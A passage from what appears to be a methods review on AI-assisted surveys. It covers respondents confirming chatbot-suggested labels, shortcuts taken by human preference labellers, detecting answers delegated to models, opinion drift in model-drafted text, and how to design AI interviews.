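The last column of the table is a calculation from their figures. Let q be the share of the chatbot's labels that the coders accepted, and C the share that respondents confirmed. Even if respondents confirmed every label the coders accepted, they must have confirmed at least (C − q)/(1 − q) of the labels the coders rejected.

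| Question | Respondents confirmed | Coders accepted | Rejected labels that respondents confirmed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% | 88% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% | 82% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% | 64% |

These minimums are rough, since the coders rejected at most a few dozen labels per question. Still, respondents seem to have confirmed most of the labels the coders thought were wrong. Barari and colleagues attribute this to acquiescence.

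Some of the gap may arise because respondents know what they meant and coders have only the text. But coders chose "none of the above" for 10% to 40% of answers, depending on the question, while respondents chose it less than 5% of the time. It seems unlikely that so many answers fitted a category in ways only the respondents could see.

The damage to overall results may be modest, since category frequencies correlated at .75 to .88 with those from other versions of the survey. A researcher estimating roughly how many people worry about inflation can probably accept this, but it is a greater concern for one linking each person's answer to their vote.

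Even if the labels were wrong, people may have said "yes" for reasons other than acquiescence. The suggested label may have shifted their own judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Or they may have trusted the chatbot to know the categories better than they did. Changing the confirmation question could help separate these explanations.

| Change | Acquiescence | Anchoring | Trust |
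|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Is this label wrong?" | People say "yes", which now rejects the label | Little change | Little change |
| Show a plainly unrelated label | People still accept it | Most people reject it | Most people reject it |
| Say that the chatbot often makes mistakes | Little change | Little change | Fewer people accept the label |
| Have people choose their own label first | People still say "yes" afterwards | Less pull from the suggestion | Some people still defer to the chatbot |

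The explanations call for different remedies. Better wording can reduce acquiescence, but it won't help much if people sincerely believe the chatbot knows best.

### People who label data

Reward models are trained on people's choices between chatbot replies, and those people may satisfice too. Krosnick's theory predicts that they will take more shortcuts late in a session, when two replies are hard to compare, and when the topic doesn't interest them.

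The harm a shortcut does depends on what it favours. If labellers sometimes pick the first reply and the order is random, this only weakens a real preference, as it does with model judges. A shortcut that favours longer replies can reverse that preference. Suppose careful labellers would prefer the shorter of two replies 55% of the time, but labellers decide 20% of comparisons by picking the longer reply. The shorter reply then wins only 44% of comparisons (0.80 × 0.55). The reward model therefore learns to favour longer replies, and randomising the order can't correct this.

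To measure fatigue, developers could show some early pairs again near the end of a session with the replies swapped. Labellers who pick the same position both times have chosen a different reply, and may be choosing by position. A control group should see its repeats early in the session, because people sometimes change their minds even when they aren't tired.

Some labelling systems show a model's suggested label for a person to check. Barari and colleagues found that people confirmed doubtful labels even for their own words. Paid labellers could do the same, since they know less about what the writer meant and may care less. If they approve nearly everything, the "human" labels will mostly be the model's output.

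### Handing the survey to a model

A respondent who pastes the questions into a chatbot skips recall and judgement completely, which is strong satisficing. The answers can still be fluent, specific and long, and a capable model will rarely fail an attention check, so the usual signs of low effort are missing. The measures researchers use to show the value of AI interviews, such as word counts and the number of reasons given, will also go up.

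Participants who use a model to draft their answers could affect comparisons between AI interviews and ordinary forms. In an online study with a flat payment, people have the strongest reason to do this in the version that requires the most writing. Guven and colleagues avoided the problem by interviewing students on site, in a room next to the interviewers.

Delegating tasks to a model is cheap and increasingly easy. Belotti and colleagues found that running any of their models on the effort tasks cost only a small fraction of what a human participant would earn. Most models still did badly at counting zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles, with average scores of 27% and 25%. But the best model on each task scored 85%, and newer releases usually did better than older ones. Belotti and colleagues also cite work by Celebi and colleagues on agents that complete online surveys in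 a web browser, with realistic mouse movements and typing. None of this shows how many respondents actually delegate.

One way to detect delegation is to include a question that a model answers too well. Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, had three models answer as 15 people from different social and economic backgrounds. The models' answers about risk, spending and careers varied with the background. But on 28 mathematics questions from an American college entrance exam, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got everything right in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made some mistakes, but its poorer characters outscored its richer ones, the reverse of the pattern among real students.

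A hard mathematics question would still be a poor test of whether any one respondent used a model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 respondents use a model to answer and all 50 get it right, while 10% of the other 950 solve it themselves. Only 34% of the 145 correct answers would come from models. A second question helps little if the same people solve both, and respondents can avoid detection by telling the model to make mistakes.

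Patterns across the whole sample may be more useful. In the experiment by Suchecki and Florès, models asked to answer as real Europeans almost never said that they had no interest in politics, although a fifth of the real people had said so. If such answers suddenly become rare in a survey, it may contain many delegated responses, even if each one looks normal.

Some people delegate only the writing, telling a model what they think and sending the text it produces. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the opinion changes in the process. A model was given a debate topic and a position on it, such as raising fuel tax and "agree", and wrote an argument for that position. There were 112 topics. A second copy of the model then read the argument and chose which of five positions it expressed.

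None of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 almost always preserved "agree strongly", but it preserved "agree" only 15% of the time and "disagree" 14%. Its most common change was from a moderate position to an extreme one. Asking it to check its work, with medium reasoning effort, raised its average from 59% to 78%, but about 30% of the moderate positions still came out as extreme, as calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures.

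A comparison with human readers on a single topic suggests that the position changes both when a model drafts an answer and when a model classifies it. A survey that collects model-drafted answers and has a model classify them involves both steps. If respondents send drafts without checking how strongly they are worded, the public will seem more divided than it is, even though each person told the model honestly what they thought.

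### Designing the interview

Open questions are most useful when a list of options would suggest answers to people, or when researchers want to know the reasons behind an opinion. Closed questions suit simple facts and comparisons with earlier surveys. When a survey uses both, the closed questions should usually come first, because the interview can change how people answer them. Researchers can measure this effect by reversing the order for a random part of the sample, as Austin and colleagues did.

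Researchers should limit follow-up questions and retest the limit whenever they change the model. They can check for fatigue by rotating the order of topics across respondents. If answers about a topic are shorter or vaguer when it comes late in the interview, the interview is probably too long.

Spoken interviews also need protection against recency effects. The interviewer in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) randomised the order of questions and answer options in a survey of 123 questions. Such systems can also detect an ambiguous answer and ask again, according to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers. They should do this sparingly, since a person with no opinion may invent one to satisfy an interviewer that keeps asking.

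A suggested answer should appear only after people have answered in their own words. Suggestions save the most work when people would otherwise have to search a long list, such as a list of occupations. Offering two or three labels in random order, with "none of these" as an equally easy choice, is safer than asking people to approve one. For a longer summary, "What should I change?" is a better question than "Is this right?", because people can't answer it with a reflexive "yes". To measure anchoring, researchers can have a random group choose a label without seeing any suggestion.

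To measure reflex agreement, they can show a few people a label that is deliberately wrong. Let w be the share who accept a wrong label, c the share who accept a right one, and C the share of ordinary suggestions that people confirm. The share of ordinary suggestions that are right is then

$$q = \frac{C - w}{c - w}$$

If people confirm 95% of ordinary suggestions, 80% of deliberately planted wrong labels and 99% of labels known to be right, then only about 79% of the ordinary suggestions are correct. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as believable as the model's real ones. If they are absurd, people will reject them more often than they reject the model's real errors, and the model will look more accurate than it is. The interviewer should correct each planted error right away so that it doesn't stay in the data or influence the next answer.
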